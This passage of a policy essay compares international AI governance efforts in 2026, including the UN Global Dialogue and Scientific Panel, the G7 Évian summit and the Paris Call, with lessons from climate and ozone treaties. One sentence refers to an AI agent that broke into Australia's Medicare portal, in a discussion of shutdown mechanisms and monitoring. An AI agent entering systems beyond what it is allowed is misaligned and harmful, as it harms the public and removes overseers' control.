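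Universal membership also matters because people can avoid a rule that covers only some countries by going to the others. If twenty countries require companies to identify any customer who rents enough chips to train a dangerous model, a customer who wants to stay anonymous can rent them in a twenty-first. Each additional country that adopts the rule leaves fewer places to do this, but only if its officials inspect data centres to check compliance.

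People in small countries may also notice failures that others miss, such as mobile-money scams that a tester in California would not think to try. But 163 delegations shared two days, and attending does not guarantee that anyone acts on what a delegate reports. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), campaigners and academics asked after the Dialogue how the organisers had shaped the agenda and used the submissions, and what it would take to include affected communities in more than a symbolic way. A short published account of which proposals the organisers took up, and why they left out others, would be an easy first answer.

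### The case for smaller groups

A small group can choose members who have something to contribute and can meet again when needed. At the G7 summit in Évian, from 15 to 17 June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues describe as unprecedented. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea took part as guests.

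At their three-day summit, the leaders of the seven governments adopted nine declarations. In the one on children, they called for services that are safe by design, chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age, and coordinated measures against AI-generated abuse images. Officials prepare such texts for months before a summit, but seven governments can still settle a disagreement over a phrase far more quickly than the 193 UN members can.

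Leaders who plan to regulate frontier systems have good reason to question the people who build them, but doing so gives company executives a chance to lobby that parents and benefits claimants do not get. Small groups of countries can also lose interest in their own work, as the G7 apparently did when its leaders left the Hiroshima Process out of their texts.

### The Paris Call

The most ambitious recent statement from a small group is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron presented on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people joined the discussions, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The first list of signatories, from the Prime Minister of Canada, had six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.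 Four civil society organisations also signed. By the next day, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

The signatories describe progress on transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, but the wording varies between versions. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to the list, while the Canadian version does not. A signatory that later objected to inspections could point to the Canadian text.

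The promises themselves are more detailed than anything in the Geneva summary's four points:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and install ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use.
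- All of them will share information about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

The words "internal use" matter because they cover agents like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, but a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone is monitoring the agent.

Other clauses are weaker than they sound. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but they will probably judge what is appropriate themselves. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires nothing of companies in countries with no such standards. The text contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc's outlet that the declaration lacks force.

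The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Their absence weakens the usual argument for small groups, that they bring together those who matter most. American and Chinese officials had both spoken at the Global Dialogue.

| | G7 at Évian, June | Global Dialogue, July | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Seven members and five guests | 163 delegations | Six on the first list, 18 by Macron's later count |
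| Companies | Six large AI companies at a lunch with leaders, and several start-ups | Took part alongside campaigners and academics | Ten on the first list |
| United States | Member | Sent a White House adviser | Took part but did not sign |
| China | Not a member | Took part | Did not sign |
| Result | Nine leaders' declarations | Co-chairs' summary | Joint promises by governments and companies |

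The Paris signatories credited several earlier efforts, including a Security Council meeting in September and the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models, but did not mention the Global Dialogue or the Scientific Panel. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France itself had not signed the Norwegian and Finnish call when it appeared.

In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate other organisations' work, like an orchestra's conductor, instead of writing new frameworks. For instance, the Paris signatories could design an incident form, and the UN could then offer it to Fiji. This makes sense, but it depends on smaller groups bringing their work to the UN, which the Paris signatories have not promised to do.

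### What non-binding UN texts have changed

A non-binding text can gain legal force when a legislator, a court or a buyer adopts it. The best example is the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. In 2017 France passed a law that requires its largest companies to look for and prevent abuses in their operations and supply chains. Germany passed a similar law in 2021, and in 2024 the EU adopted a directive that cites the Principles, though the EU has since cut the number of companies it covers. Microsoft and Google also refer to the Principles in their human rights policies but, as Nighat Dad complained in Geneva, due diligence on paper can come too late to affect a product.

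Some signs of the same process have appeared in AI. The preamble of the EU's AI Act cites a non-binding comment by the UN committee on children's rights about the digital environment. In 2024 Chile's government updated its AI policy and introduced an AI bill after completing UNESCO's readiness assessment, and UNESCO presents both as following its Recommendation. The bill also sorts AI by risk as the EU does, so UNESCO was only one of the influences on it.

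Resolution 78/265 has had its clearest effects inside the UN. The Assembly cited it when creating the Panel and the Dialogue, and made "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI the first of the Dialogue's themes. Its influence outside the UN is hard to isolate. If a country requires labels on AI-generated images, its officials may have taken the idea from the resolution, the EU or China, and similarities between the texts are not enough to identify the source.

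UN texts are better at directing the UN's own staff. In December 2025 the Assembly asked UN agencies to map what they offer in AI capacity-building and report to the Dialogue, which they did seven months later. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing day, records a count of 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of those initiatives involved more than one body. A ministry looking for a course can now find one more easily, and donors can see how much work the agencies may be duplicating.

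A government can apply parts of the resolution through its own contracts without waiting for a treaty. Its health ministry, for example, could copy the items on testing, complaints and incident reports into its next chatbot contract and add the numbers the resolution leaves out. Ordinary contract law would then require the supplier to meet those terms.

### How long evidence took to become law on climate and ozone

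Diplomats often compare the Scientific Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports governments use in climate negotiations. Its history suggests how long the path from shared evidence to binding duties can be:

| Step | Year | Years after the IPCC's creation | Same interval after the AI Panel's appointment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments create the IPCC | 1988 | 0 | 2026 |
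| First scientific assessment | 1990 | 2 | 2028 |
| UN climate convention, without binding numerical limits | 1992 | 4 | 2030 |
| Kyoto Protocol, with limits for richer countries | 1997 | 9 | 2035 |
| Kyoto Protocol takes effect | 2005 | 17 | 2043 |

The AI Panel is already ahead of this timetable, since it published a preliminary report within five months of its appointment. But many governments found it too expensive to act on climate even when they had good evidence and a treaty, so science was not the main cause of delay. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, Canada withdrew from it, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012.

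The treaties on the ozone layer worked much faster. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the Protocol took effect in January 1989. About two dozen countries signed at the start, and every UN member had joined by 2009. Members helped to bring in the rest by restricting trade in the chemicals with non-members and, from 1990, through a fund that paid developing countries' extra costs of complying.

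Helpfully, a small number of companies make the most dangerous AI products, as was the case with ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone precedent also suggests that a small group of countries can start a rule that later becomes universal if the group includes the main producers and gives other countries a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. If an AI treaty had a similar condition based on computing power, the United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, could keep the treaty from taking effect even if every other country ratified it.

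### Doubts about the Panel's independence

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues at a Swedish university argued that the Panel had not shown it was independent of industry or governments. Its preliminary report lists its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector, but gives no amounts or conditions. The Panel had not published its members' interests. It criticised companies for testing their own models, yet relied heavily on evidence from them. It presented a broad consensus and added only that "no member endorses every point", although readers would have learned more from knowing where the 40 experts disagreed.

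Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, raises related concerns in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He counts four Panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. He also says governments could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel, so its members have to write their own. Governments had not wanted the UN's digital technology office to run the Panel's secretariat, but according to Tucker and colleagues, it now does, and it has policy aims of its own.

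Tucker and colleagues state that none of this is evidence of capture. In the Panel's defence, its members had less than four months between their first meeting and their first report, and excluding everyone from industry would remove some of the people who understand frontier systems best. But a government looking for an excuse to ignore the Panel does not need proof of capture. Britain anticipated this problem in February, when it asked the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

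Most of the remedies are easy. Members already have to disclose conflicts of interest under resolution 79/325, so the Panel could publish the declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts. Under the resolution, donations should also be public. The Panel could state who produced each important figure and bar members from drafting passages about their employers. Protecting the Panel from its donors would be harder, because governments would have to pay into a common fund that no single donor could threaten to withdraw.

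Full independence from governments also has a drawback. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the AI Panel, and richer countries strongly opposed it. The Panel can therefore publish quickly and frankly, but governments can easily ignore its findings.

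### Slowness and the lack of enforcement

A forum that meets for two days a year cannot keep up with models that change every few months. The Panel can partly make up for this with its briefs, and its co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year. Binding rules take longer to write. The Assembly began work on a convention against cybercrime in December 2019 and adopted it in December 2024, and 40 states must ratify it before it takes effect. Human rights groups opposed it because they feared it would help governments spy on critics, which shows that a universal forum can produce a binding text that many people think makes them less safe.

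The UN can act quickly when the major powers want it to. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Only 15 governments had to agree on the text, and all of them felt threatened. A disaster caused by AI might produce a similar order, but officials would be writing the rules in a hurry, after the harm had been done.

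Critics are right that neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can enforce anything, but the same is true of the G7's declarations and the Paris Call, so the lack of enforcement is a weaker argument for small groups than it may seem. Enforcement of most international rules comes from national law and from the embarrassment or lost trade that follows when others notice a breach, and the UN process has no regular way to detect one.

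Every few years the Human Rights Council reviews the record of each UN member, and other governments ask questions and make recommendations in public. In a similar review for AI, they could ask a government which frontier models its officials had examined, how many incidents developers had reported to it, and what it had done about them. The main weakness is that a powerful state can stay away, as the United States did from its own human rights review in November 2025. But a review would at least make an absence visible, and most governments would probably rather face awkward questions than be seen to stay away.

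### The tests of 2027

A new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027 and could give lower priority to Guterres's framework on AI risks and his unfinished capacity-building fund.

The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, according to the Dialogue's official page, are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because the Assembly also told them to consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, so governments will have to negotiate some wording. An earlier draft of resolution 79/325, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), included a commitment to a substantive chapter on AI governance in the Compact's review, but the final text has the milder phrase "common understandings".

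Those understandings could be as general as the four points from Geneva, but they would be more useful if they required governments to do something they do not already do, such as naming an office that receives reports of AI incidents at any hour. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* reports that diplomats who met in New York in February 2026 thought the Dialogue's credibility depended on concrete outcomes, even small ones.

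The United Nations (2026) announced that the Scientific Panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027. If it explains how the members reached their conclusions and where they disagreed, the faults critics saw in the preliminary report will look like a new body's early mistakes.

Governments can decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue when they hold the Compact's high-level review. They agreed in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* to hold it during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues place it in May, alongside the Dialogue. Some participants in the discussion they report took the review to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution is less clear, since it provides for annual meetings but sets a place and occasion only for 2026 and 2027. The Panel's members serve until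 February 2029, so if the Dialogue lapsed, they would still have to write reports but would lose the main audience for them.

The United States could force another vote, but based on the February 2026 figures it would lose. A lack of money is probably the greater threat, because a majority in the Assembly can renew a meeting without paying for anyone to attend. Governments will also have other places to take their proposals. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and that Britain wants to bring international AI standards to that year's G20, which includes both the United States and China.
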